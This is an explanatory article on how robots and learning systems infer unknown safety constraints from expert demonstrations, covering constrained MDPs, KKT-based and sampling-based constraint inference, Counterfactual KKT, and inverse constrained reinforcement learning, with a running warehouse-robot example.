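# Learning safety constraints from demonstrations when the hazards are not known in advance

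## Learning what to avoid without a list of hazards

In robotics and machine learning, methods for learning safety constraints from demonstrations infer what a machine must avoid from recordings of experts doing a task safely. Designers can write rules against the dangers they foresee, but they will not think of all of them. A *hazard* is anything in the world that can cause the harm in question, whether or not anyone has named it. A *constraint* is a rule that forbids some states or actions, whatever the task.

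In a simple case, a warehouse robot has to carry parcels from the shelves to a packing table. The straight route crosses an aisle and takes 10 seconds. Every human driver instead takes a 14-second detour, because the aisle floor is slippery. The robot's designers know nothing about the floor and have only recordings of the drivers. The building also has an open lift shaft elsewhere, which no delivery ever passes.

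### Why a task and a list of dangers are not enough

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the agent is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A reward that depends on one aspect of the environment gives all the others a weight of zero, so even a tiny gain on the task outweighs any amount of damage elsewhere. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this idea into a small test world. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, while a separate performance score deducts 5 points for leaving a box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner, positions that the agent cannot undo.

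Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer can penalise breaking the vase, but that it may not be feasible to find and penalise every other kind of harm the robot might do, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall. They compare this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of stating efficiently what an action leaves unchanged. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) traces part of the trouble to the models that machines plan with. Nobody can list every condition an action's success depends on, or every indirect effect it will have, so the models leave out details that turn out to matter. A warehouse map that records walls and shelves but not friction is one example.

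People leave some rules unstated because they are too obvious. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would not think to warn the friend against breaking your plates, and you might well forget to warn a household robot.

Professional hazard analysts identify more hazards than a forgetful householder would, but how many more is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list to compare against. Researchers can, however, compare lists with each other. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, held two workshops on the same day about one service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Each had five staff members of matched backgrounds, and both used the same diagram of the work and the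 same facilitators. One workshop listed 61 risks and the other 72, and less than half of either list appeared in the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. The workshops used different techniques and one ran three times as long, which must explain some of the difference, but the shared facilitators should have made the lists more alike.

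People also miss some kinds of hazard more often than others. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (2020), Uddin, Albert and colleagues showed 287 workers, with an average of 13 years' experience, photographs of building sites on which 17 safety professionals had already identified the hazards. The workers recognised more than 60% of the hazards involving gravity and 44% of the electrical ones, but only about 15% of those involving pressure, 8% of the chemical ones and 5% of those involving radiation. Some of these categories contained as few as five hazards, and photographs show chemical hazards poorly. Even so, a list built from what people notice will probably leave out most of the hazards in some categories. Checklists may add to the problem because people who use one can end up looking only for what is on it, according to earlier research cited in the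 paper.

Language models now draft such lists too. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used models from five vendors to apply a method for identifying how each command a controller can give could be unsafe. The models listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The software creates four slots for every command and requires the model to fill each one or justify leaving it out, so the analysis covers every command in its description of the system. But a model also writes that description, in free text, and the software creates no slots for a command the model leaves out.

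Recent recalls of driverless taxis show how a list of hazards grows incident by incident. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. A second recall in November followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or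 injuries from the closed lanes, and it maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do.

The two recalls illustrate different problems. A list of hazards can easily miss a case like an officer who drops out of sight while directing traffic. Closed lanes were a known hazard by June at the latest, but the cars still failed to recognise some of them in November, which shows that naming a hazard does not enable a machine to recognise new instances of it.

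*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests that gaps in hand-written specifications will matter more over time, because more capable systems will be better at finding and exploiting them.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The warehouse example can illustrate the field's standard terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including the robot's position, speed and load. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as steer or brake. The *dynamics* describe how states follow from earlier states and actions, including how fast the robot can stop. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is a number for each step that measures progress on the task. If the robot loses one point per second, its total reward is −10 for the aisle and −14 for the detour. A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert doing a task without breaking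 the constraint.

A *feature* is a measurable property of a state or action, such as the friction of the floor under the robot's wheels. The choice of features determines how widely a constraint applies. A constraint based on map coordinates protects the robot in only one aisle, while one based on friction covers every slippery floor in the building, as long as the robot can measure friction.

States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. The constrained version (CMDP) adds further quantities that limit what the agent may do. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as a process with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict the choice of policy. With a single constraint, and without an extra term for randomness that some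 versions include, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

Here π is the policy, and s and a are the state and action at step t. The function r gives the reward, and c gives a separate, non-negative cost. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over the runs the policy might produce. The agent maximises expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost at or below a limit ε.

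Suppose the cost is 1 when the robot crosses the slippery aisle and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost of a delivery is the probability that the robot crosses the aisle, so a limit of 0.05 lets it cross on one delivery in twenty. This is a *soft* constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a soft constraint can permit visits to states with a very high cost, as long as the chance of reaching them is small enough.

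Setting ε = 0 makes the constraint *hard*. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends a hard constraint when an unsafe state represents a wrecked robot or a car accident, because any positive limit builds an arbitrary level of acceptable risk into the problem statement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers another formulation, which allows some cost but applies the limit to each run separately, so that good runs cannot offset a bad one.

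### Forbidden states and penalised states

A penalty can produce the same behaviour as a constraint until conditions change. A robot that loses one point per second, plus 5 points for crossing the slippery aisle, scores −15 on the short route and −14 on the detour, so it takes the detour. If a stack of pallets lengthens the detour to 20 seconds, the detour's score falls to −20 and the robot crosses the aisle instead. A robot that is forbidden to enter the aisle still takes the detour.

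Liu and colleagues make the same point in general form. A short path through some state earns a reward of 10, a longer path that avoids it earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. A penalty of 1 + η on the state, for any positive η, explains this choice because it lowers the short path's reward to 9 − η. In a new setting where the longer path earns only 9 − 2η, an agent with the same penalty takes the short path through the state, while an agent constrained to avoid the state still takes the longer one.

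*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) motivates learning constraints with the example of an autonomous car, which must avoid collisions outright rather than merely be penalized for them. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, but accepts that a penalty is often the more natural choice for something to discourage or trade off. In the warehouse, tyre wear might be an example. Writing a rule as a constraint does not make the rule correct, and a system that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new examples.

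### Three meanings of "unseen hazard"

Researchers and engineers often want a machine to cope with hazards it has not seen, but "unseen" can mean at least three things.

An *unseen instance* is a new occurrence of a kind of hazard that the data cover. For example, a leaking pipe makes the floor of another aisle slippery, and no driver has been there since the leak started. A constraint in terms of friction would handle this, unlike one in terms of coordinates.

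With *changed conditions*, the hazard is known but the task, the dynamics or the place is new. The original aisle is still as slippery, but the robot now carries twice the load and needs more room to stop. The drivers' behaviour may have shown where a light vehicle has to brake, which depends on the vehicle as well as the floor. Control theorists call the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided under given dynamics a backward reachable tube, which changes with the dynamics. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from road traffic, where the safe gap between merging cars depends on speed, congestion and weather.

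An *unseen kind* is a type of hazard that no training example reflects. The lift shaft is one, because the drivers have no reason to go near it. They avoid it without changing their routes, so their safe runs would look the same if the shaft were solid floor.

A method can do well on one of these and fail on another, so a claim that it "generalises to unseen hazards" means little unless we know which one the claim refers to.

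### Where the missing knowledge might come from

When designers do not supply a list of hazards, a robot can use other ways to avoid them. It can look for shortcuts that experts pass up, since drivers who want to be quick but take four seconds longer on every trip to stay out of the aisle probably have a reason. A robot that keeps to what the drivers did can also be fairly safe without knowing what is dangerous in the rest of the building. Failures and near misses point to a danger directly, but somebody has to encounter it first. Without knowing the particular hazard, the robot can still slow down, stop or ask for help when its surroundings are unlike anything in the recordings. A model trained on large amounts of text and images might even recognise the danger of the lift shaft, because it can associate an open shaft with falling although nobody has fallen in this warehouse.

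The first of these ideas grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward an expert pursues from the expert's behaviour. Researchers developed IRL because rewards are hard to write by hand. Recording a good driver, for example, is much easier than stating exactly what the driver optimises, and Kim and colleagues argue that the same is true of constraints. Control engineers developed a closely related method, inverse optimal control. Both methods usually took the constraints as given and inferred the objective.

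Chou and colleagues reversed this in 2018, taking the objective as given and looking for the constraints. They fixed the objective because, if the slippery floor is treated only as one more penalty, an observer cannot tell whether a driver took the detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour was the better route anyway. Liu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity, in which many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations. Most methods avoid it by assuming that the reward is known.

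The problem is generally called inverse constraint learning, and it has two main branches. The branch from control theory works from the mathematical conditions that an optimal run must satisfy. It needs few demonstrations but typically requires known dynamics. The other branch, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), trains policies by reinforcement learning as part of the inference. It can handle unknown dynamics, but it usually needs far more data, and the machine may break the constraint it is trying to learn while it explores. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to combine the two branches in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Some recent work, such as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), estimates how safe individual states are, including states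 that no demonstration visits, and trains a policy on those estimates instead of trying to recover the constraint.

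## Inferring forbidden states from the shortcuts experts do not take

If the warehouse drivers drive as well as possible and care only about time, some rule must be keeping them from taking the 10-second aisle instead of the 14-second detour. The same reasoning applies to any optimal expert, meaning one who chooses the best permitted way of doing the task by some measure, such as time. Any way that does better on that measure must break a constraint. Chou and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm in 2018, and several later methods build on it.

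"Cheaper" here means having a lower *task cost*, which is whatever the expert tries to minimize, such as time, distance or effort. Task cost is the negative of the reward. It is separate from the cost in a constrained Markov decision process, which measures harm.

This inference assumes that the expert is optimal or close to it. The observer must know the task cost to tell which routes have a lower cost than the expert's. The observer must also know the dynamics, or have a good model of them, because avoiding a route that the vehicle cannot physically follow is not evidence of a rule. For example, a driver who never takes a certain corner at full speed may be obeying a speed limit or may be unable to make the turn at that speed.

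If the premises hold, at least one state or action on the shortcut is forbidden, but we cannot infer which one or why. A slippery floor and a company rule against using the aisle would produce the same recordings.

### Turning cheaper routes into forbidden cells

The demonstrations don't include the lower-cost trajectories, so the algorithm has to generate them. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which treats each trajectory, with all its states and actions, as one point in a high-dimensional space. The algorithm starts from a trajectory that has a lower cost than the demonstration and satisfies all the known constraints, including the dynamics, control limits, start and goal. It picks a random direction, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of such trajectories, and repeats. As the number of steps grows, the samples approach an even spread over the set. The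 sampling is efficient for linear dynamics with a quadratic cost and slower for more complicated systems.

The next step is to divide the space into cells and look for a labelling O, where O(z) is 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. A demonstration may pass only through allowed cells, and a cheaper run must pass through at least one forbidden cell:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0,\qquad\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper run}} O(z)\ \ge\ 1 .$$

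Each demonstration gives one equation, and each sampled run gives one inequality. Together they form an integer program, a problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, and standard software can search for a labelling that satisfies all of them.

Usually many labellings fit the demonstrations. To find cells that must be forbidden, the algorithm takes each unvisited cell in turn, assumes it is allowed and runs the solver again. If no labelling fits under that assumption, the cell must be forbidden. The algorithm can also choose a single labelling as a best guess by adding a preference, for example that neighbouring cells tend to have the same label. This improved the results in the experiments, but the guess is not guaranteed to be correct.

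A long run that scores better than the expert's is weak evidence about which cells are forbidden. If it passes through five cells of unknown status, it rules out only the case in which all five are allowed, which is one in 32 of the possible labellings of cells as allowed or forbidden. A run with only one unknown cell rules out half of them. In general, a run of T steps whose two ends are safe rules out at most 2^(G−T+2) of the 2^G labellings of G cells.

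For this reason the algorithm keeps most of a demonstration fixed and varies one short segment. Suppose a driver steers around a puddle. The algorithm moves only one waypoint, half a metre towards the puddle. If the new route is shorter and the vehicle could drive it, the moved waypoint must be on forbidden ground, because the driver has shown that all the others are safe. This works for task costs that add up step by step, like time or distance, because reducing the cost of one segment then reduces the total.

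This inference yields nothing on a straight segment of a demonstration if the task cost is distance, because no shorter path exists. A theorem in the same paper also shows a limit on how far inside a forbidden region the method can identify states as unsafe.

The cells can also be ranges of a feature, such as slope. In one experiment, a simulated robot crosses hilly terrain, where it slips if the slope is 0.05 or more. Chou and colleagues divided up the range of possible slopes instead of the map, and recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration (one of the dividing lines happened to lie at 0.05). Dividing up the range of floor friction could reveal a limit in the warehouse in the same way, provided that somebody had thought to include friction as a feature.

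The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a grid is impractical for a system like a robot arm. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the cells with shapes such as boxes, whose edges the algorithm has to find. It also replaced the equations of motion with a simulator. Shapes let the algorithm draw conclusions about states that no run has visited. For instance, if two corners of a box are forbidden, so is everything between them.

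When the number of boxes is unknown, the algorithm adds boxes until it can explain all the data. With too few boxes, the regions it marks as safe are no longer guaranteed to be safe. Chou and colleagues point out that data alone can never establish that there are enough boxes, since part of the constraint, such as the warehouse's lift shaft, may not have affected any demonstration.

### A grid small enough to count

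The 2018 paper includes an example small enough to count every possible unsafe set. An agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid, stepping to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and tries to reach its goal by the shortest path. The forbidden cells form a U. Each of the 25 cells could be allowed or forbidden, so there are 2^25 possible unsafe sets, or about 33.6 million, before any demonstration. Chou and colleagues counted how many remained after each of four demonstrations, first using only the fact that the demonstrations were safe and then also using every path shorter than the one demonstrated.

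| Demonstrations | Possible unsafe sets, using safe runs only | Possible unsafe sets, adding cheaper runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations pass through 17 different cells, which leaves 8 cells unknown and 2^8 = 256 possible sets of forbidden cells. We cannot infer from safe runs alone that any of the eight is forbidden, because the same runs would be possible on a grid with no forbidden cells.

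The shortcuts that the experts do not take show that six of the eight cells are forbidden and that at least one of the other two is. More demonstrations would not determine whether it is one or both, or which one, because no task in this grid has a shortcut that passes through only one of the two. A cautious robot can treat both as forbidden and lose the use of at most one harmless cell.

### Using the conditions for an optimum

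Sampling is difficult for systems with complicated dynamics, and inferring forbidden states from better routes the expert did not take assumes that the expert found the best permitted route. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids both difficulties by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem must satisfy. They require only local optimality, meaning that no small permitted change to the run would improve it.

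Let ξ be the demonstrated run and J(ξ) its task cost. The unknown constraint is g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0, where θ stands for the numbers to be found, such as the edges of a box. Without the terms for the dynamics and other known constraints, the conditions are

$$g(\xi,\theta)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,g(\xi,\theta)=0,\qquad \nabla J(\xi)+\lambda\,\nabla g(\xi,\theta)=0 .$$

The first condition is that the run satisfies the constraint. The symbol λ is the *multiplier*, which measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert, or roughly how much the task cost would fall per unit if the boundary were relaxed. A multiplier cannot be negative, and because its product with g is zero, it can be positive only where the run touches the boundary. Under the last equation, if moving in some direction would still lower the task cost, the constraint must oppose that move equally strongly.

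The solver takes the run ξ as known and looks for values of θ and λ that satisfy the conditions, whereas ordinary planning starts from a known θ and looks for ξ.

Suppose a driver passes a spill on the floor. The straight line to the goal is at sideways position y = 0, the task cost is y², and the driver was recorded passing at y = 2 metres. The spill extends to an unknown position θ, so the constraint is θ − y ≤ 0. At y = 2 the task cost has a slope of 2y = 4, so the driver could lower the cost by moving closer to the line. The balance equation becomes 4 − λ = 0, so λ = 4. Since λ is positive, the driver must be at the boundary, and θ = 2.

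If the driver had gone straight ahead at y = 0, the slope would be zero and so would λ. We would learn only that the spill does not cross the line. Papadimitriou and Li (2023) likewise caution in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* that inference can be inaccurate when demonstrations do not interact with the constraint.

With weaker assumptions about the expert, each demonstration reveals less about the constraints. In one two-dimensional example, Chou and colleagues sampled runs that scored better than the expert's route around an obstacle, and could mark a whole block as forbidden. Using the KKT conditions, which assume only that no small change would improve the route, they could not mark any area as forbidden, because an infinitely thin wall would explain the route equally well.

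In practice, though, sampling is never complete, and the KKT method can do better than the sampling method. The 2020 paper describes a robot bartender with a seven-jointed arm, which must not spill the drink, hit the furniture or come too close to the customer. Both methods had to infer 15 unknown numbers from five imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The KKT method recovered the true safe and unsafe regions, while the sampling method did not learn that the bar top and the cabinet were off limits. Both methods had to check 18 points on the arm for collisions, which limited how many shortcuts the sampling method could use.

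### Counterfactual KKT

These methods need equations of motion or a simulator, and most also need the form of the constraint to be specified. Counterfactual KKT, a method Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, has neither requirement. It needs only safe demonstrations and a known reward, and it represents the constraint with a neural network ĝ whose output is meant to be positive for forbidden states. A *counterfactual* is a run the expert could have made but did not. The method has five steps.

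1. Train a second network on the recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and action. This is the learned dynamics model.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and add random noise to the expert's actions, producing 64 altered versions. Simulate each one in the learned model from the same starting state. Simulate the expert's unaltered actions in the same way, so that the comparison is between two simulations.
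3. Score each simulated run by its discounted reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state. Without that estimate, a run could score well by rushing into a dead end.
4. Keep the altered runs that score higher than the expert's, and treat them as violations.
5. Train ĝ on the kept runs and the demonstrations together.

The rule in the fourth step applies the earlier argument about shortcuts to short stretches, and Zhang and colleagues prove it for the ideal case. If every step of a higher-scoring run were permitted, one could follow that run for 24 steps, continue in the best permitted way, and do better than the expert without breaking the constraint. That is impossible if the expert is optimal, so at least one of the 24 steps must violate the constraint.

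The proof assumes that the expert is optimal over the whole run and that the model and the estimates of future reward are exact. The method meets none of these conditions, so Zhang and colleagues compared the kept runs with the true constraints, which they had hidden from the algorithm. On five simulated robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the kept runs violated the true constraints at least once.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the rule. On these tasks the noise had a standard deviation of 2, while actions could range only from −1 to 1, so many of the altered runs might have broken the constraint anyway. The paper compares the runs the rule kept with a separate set of imperfect runs, in which violations were less frequent, but not with the altered runs the rule rejected.

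Training uses two losses, which are measures of error that the network learns to reduce. The *counterfactual loss* is the average over the kept runs of

$$\max\{\,m-\bar g_k,\;0\,\}^2 ,$$

where ḡₖ is the average output of ĝ along run k and m is a positive margin. It pushes the outputs up on runs that probably contain a violation. In theory only one step of such a run has to be forbidden, so raising the average could also mark harmless states. In the tests at least three quarters of the states on the kept runs were real violations, which makes the average a reasonable shortcut for these tasks.

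The *KKT loss*, which applies to the demonstrations, penalises the network for marking the expert's states as forbidden, for departures from the balance equation, and for a positive multiplier away from the boundary. A further term keeps the outputs on the expert's states close to zero, so that the network does not place all of those states deep inside the allowed region. The loss is an approximation inspired by the KKT conditions, because it calculates the multiplier from the output of ĝ instead of solving for it and applies the balance equation to each step separately. Zhang and colleagues tried applying the equation to whole runs, but on two tasks the losses became infinite or undefined.

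Neither loss was sufficient on its own. With the counterfactual loss alone, the network ranked states fairly well by danger but put the boundary in the wrong place, and it rejected every step in the test data on all five tasks. With the KKT loss alone, it allowed too many steps on four of the five. With both, the share of steps it allowed was much closer to the true share.

Zhang and colleagues mainly compared Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, an inverse constrained reinforcement learning method that also uses runs which may break the constraint. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover. The mean overlap was 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. For each method, they labelled the 15% of positions with the highest outputs as unsafe, to put the methods on a common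 scale. The scores therefore reflect how well a method ranks positions more than where it would draw the boundary itself.

On the five robot tasks, policies trained with the learned constraint broke the true one 34.6% to 96.8% less often than policies trained with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, whose violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1,000. The smallest was for a running robot, from 83.0 to 54.3, a difference that could be due to chance, given ten repetitions and a standard deviation of about 50 steps for each method. A two-legged walking robot still broke its speed limit on 74 steps per 1,000. The method learns the constraint without unsafe data, but in these tests the later policy training did use the imperfect runs, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as forbidden.

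When the form of the constraint is known, a separate variant in the paper combines learned dynamics with the exact KKT conditions to solve for the unknown number. Given one demonstration per system, it came close to the true value on three of four systems. On the fourth, a four-legged robot that had to keep its position above −3.0, it estimated the limit as −2.05. This estimate is cautious, since it forbids some safe positions and allows no unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues link the error to the demonstration, which fitted the KKT conditions less well than the others did. The variant also requires every demonstrated position to be allowed, so the expert apparently never went below −2.05 and never reached the true boundary.

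In all of these tests, the robot faces the same hazard that shaped the expert's behaviour, in the same environment. The tests measure how well the method recovers a constraint that the expert was visibly obeying. They do not cover changed conditions or unseen kinds of hazard.

### Experts who detour out of habit or error

People also take long routes for reasons unrelated to safety. A driver may have learned the detour on the first day and never tried another route, or may misjudge which route is faster. In either case, an algorithm that assumes the driver's choice is optimal would mark the aisle as forbidden.

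One remedy is to ignore small savings. If the expert's task cost is at most a fraction δ above the best possible, a route can be inferred to be unsafe only if its cost is below the expert's cost divided by 1 + δ. For drivers who are within 20% of the best time, the cutoff is 14/1.2, or about 11.7 seconds, so the 10-second aisle still counts as forbidden. If they might be 50% slower than necessary, the cutoff drops to 9.3 seconds, and the detour no longer shows that the aisle is forbidden. The allowance reduces false conclusions, but a large one can leave little to learn, as Chou and colleagues note.

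They also tried a gradual version on people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. Routes below 90% of the driver's cost counted as certainly unsafe, and the probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero as the cost rose from 90% to 100%. The algorithm produced a usable map of the obstacle, though with the largest error of any experiment in the paper.

Runs from other experts can also correct a mistake that only some experts make. One driver who uses the aisle without breaking the constraint shows that it is allowed, whatever the others do. In the 2019 version, Chou and colleagues let the program discard supposedly unsafe runs that conflict with the rest of the data and search for the constraint that fits as many of the supposedly unsafe runs as possible. This does not help when all the drivers share a habit. If the same instructor taught everyone to avoid an aisle that was under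 repair years ago, the recordings will look just as they would if the floor were slippery.

The KKT methods handle imperfect experts by minimizing violations of the KKT conditions instead of requiring the conditions to hold exactly. Papadimitriou and Li found that this worked on a simulated robot arm whose movements deviated from the planned optimum. Chou and colleagues warn that the formal guarantee is then hard to keep, because nobody knows in general how much a demonstration with a given excess task cost will violate the conditions.

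A driver who dislikes sharp turns may be driving optimally for a task cost that includes comfort. An observer who leaves comfort out of that cost may mistake the preference for a safety constraint. Even small errors in the task cost can make the learned constraints much less accurate. In *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024) deliberately used slightly wrong task costs in eight simulated scenes with obstacles. The weights on the robot's state added up to 1, and they moved 0.01 from one weight to another. The overlap between the learned and true obstacles fell from 0.994 to 0.494, or to 0.244 when they moved the same amount in the other direction. A misplaced obstacle can leave part of the real one unmarked, so a wrong task cost can lead the robot into unsafe areas as well as keep it out of safe ones.

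Their remedy is to learn the task cost from the same demonstrations. The algorithm cuts each run into short segments, estimates the weights for each, and sets aside segments with unusual estimates, assuming the unknown constraint affected the expert there. It then learns the task cost from the remaining segments and uses it to find the constraint. In the simulated scenes, this brought the overlap back to 0.994. On a real robot arm, the algorithm also set aside some segments that the constraint had not affected. The approach can work only if the constraint does not affect the expert for part of the run. It can learn a dislike of sharp turns because that preference shows throughout a trip, but it would treat a habit of avoiding one particular aisle as a constraint.

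Assuming too little about the task cost causes the opposite problem. Chou and colleagues tested this with two demonstrations that went around a box. When they allowed 20 unknown positive weights, the algorithm still recovered the box exactly, because every combination of positive weights favours short routes. When they allowed only two weights but let them be negative as well, it learned nothing, because an expert who wanted the longest possible route might have made the same detours in an empty room.

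## Learning constraint functions with reinforcement learning

The methods in the previous section work best when the expert is optimal or close to it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually makes the weaker assumption that experts take better routes more often than worse ones. A driver who takes the 14-second detour on every trip probably has a reason, while a single detour may just be a bad choice.

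### Giving every route a probability

This idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy model in 2008. In that model, the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its return, which is the total reward it collects. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added constraints. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a run ξ is

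$$P(\xi\mid C)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \xi \text{ avoids } C\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{avoiding}\ C} e^{\beta R(\xi')} .$$

Here R(ξ) is the return, and Z(C) is the sum of the exponentials over all permitted runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β describes how carefully the expert optimises. At β = 0 every permitted run is equally likely, and when β is large the expert almost always takes the best one.

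Suppose there are only two routes, a shortcut with a return of −1 and a detour with a return of −2, and β is 1. The warehouse routes, at −10 and −14, give the same probabilities if β is 0.25, because only the difference in βR matters. With both routes open, the probability of a detour is e⁻² / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 0.27, and the probability of five detours in a row is about 0.0014. With the shortcut forbidden, the detour is the only route, so five detours have a probability of 1. Forbidding the shortcut therefore makes the five recordings about 700 times as likely. It would make a single recording less than four times as likely.

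This calculation treats the five trips as independent choices, which they are not if the drivers share a habit.

We can add a third route, a long loop with a return of −6, that no expert took and hardly any would have taken even if it were allowed. Forbidding the loop while the shortcut stays open raises the probability of five detours only from 0.00137 to 0.00141. But forbidding something no expert did can never make the recordings less likely, so a program that only maximises likelihood will forbid everything outside the recordings. Any method based on this model needs some way to prevent that.

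### The fewest constraints that explain the recordings

Scobee and Sastry look for a short list of constraints. The returns of the recorded runs are fixed, so the only way to make the data more likely is to shrink Z(C) by forbidding runs that are likely under the model but absent from the data. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, action or feature.

1. Under the constraints found so far, compute the share of expected runs that would touch each candidate at least once.
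2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration touches, and forbid the remaining one with the largest share.
3. Repeat until a further constraint barely improves the match between the expected runs and the recorded ones.

The third step prevents the search from forbidding everything. It measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Someone has to choose the threshold for "barely", and a low threshold adds more false constraints, especially with few demonstrations.

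The search is greedy, meaning that it adds the best single candidate at each step and never removes one. No known algorithm finds the best combination efficiently in general. But Scobee and Sastry prove that two greedy choices cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would cover, and that this figure stays above 63% no matter how many constraints the search adds.

On a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the search identified forbidden cells, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so hardly any run would have included that move even if it had been allowed.

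Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward by applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The search then detected the obstacle from the change in routes, although it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three harmless ones. Such a comparison could also help when experts act out of habit. If older recordings show that the warehouse drivers used the aisle until a certain week, their detour is probably not just a habit they learned on their first day.

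The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one driver cuts across the slippery aisle even once, the method drops the aisle from its candidate constraints. The formula is also exact only when actions have predictable results.

### A neural network in place of the list

Checking candidates one by one is impractical when states are continuous, as they are for a robot with many joint angles and speeds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output ranges from 0 for forbidden to 1 for allowed. Multiplying the outputs for all the steps of a run τ gives ζ(τ), a score for the whole run. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights θ to make the demonstrations more likely, is

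$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{learner}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The learner is a policy trained under the current constraint. Following the gradient raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. The two effects cancel where both go equally often.

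Training alternates between the policy and the constraint:

1. Train the learner by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can while staying within the current constraint.
2. Record some of the learner's runs.
3. Update ζ by comparing these runs with the expert's, and return to the first step.

At the start ζ permits nearly everything, so a simulated warehouse robot would drive through the slippery aisle. The update then lowers ζ there, because the robot used the aisle and no expert did. The robot tries the next-fastest route, and this repeats until it drives much as the experts do. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that grows as ζ falls below 1, to discourage needless bans.

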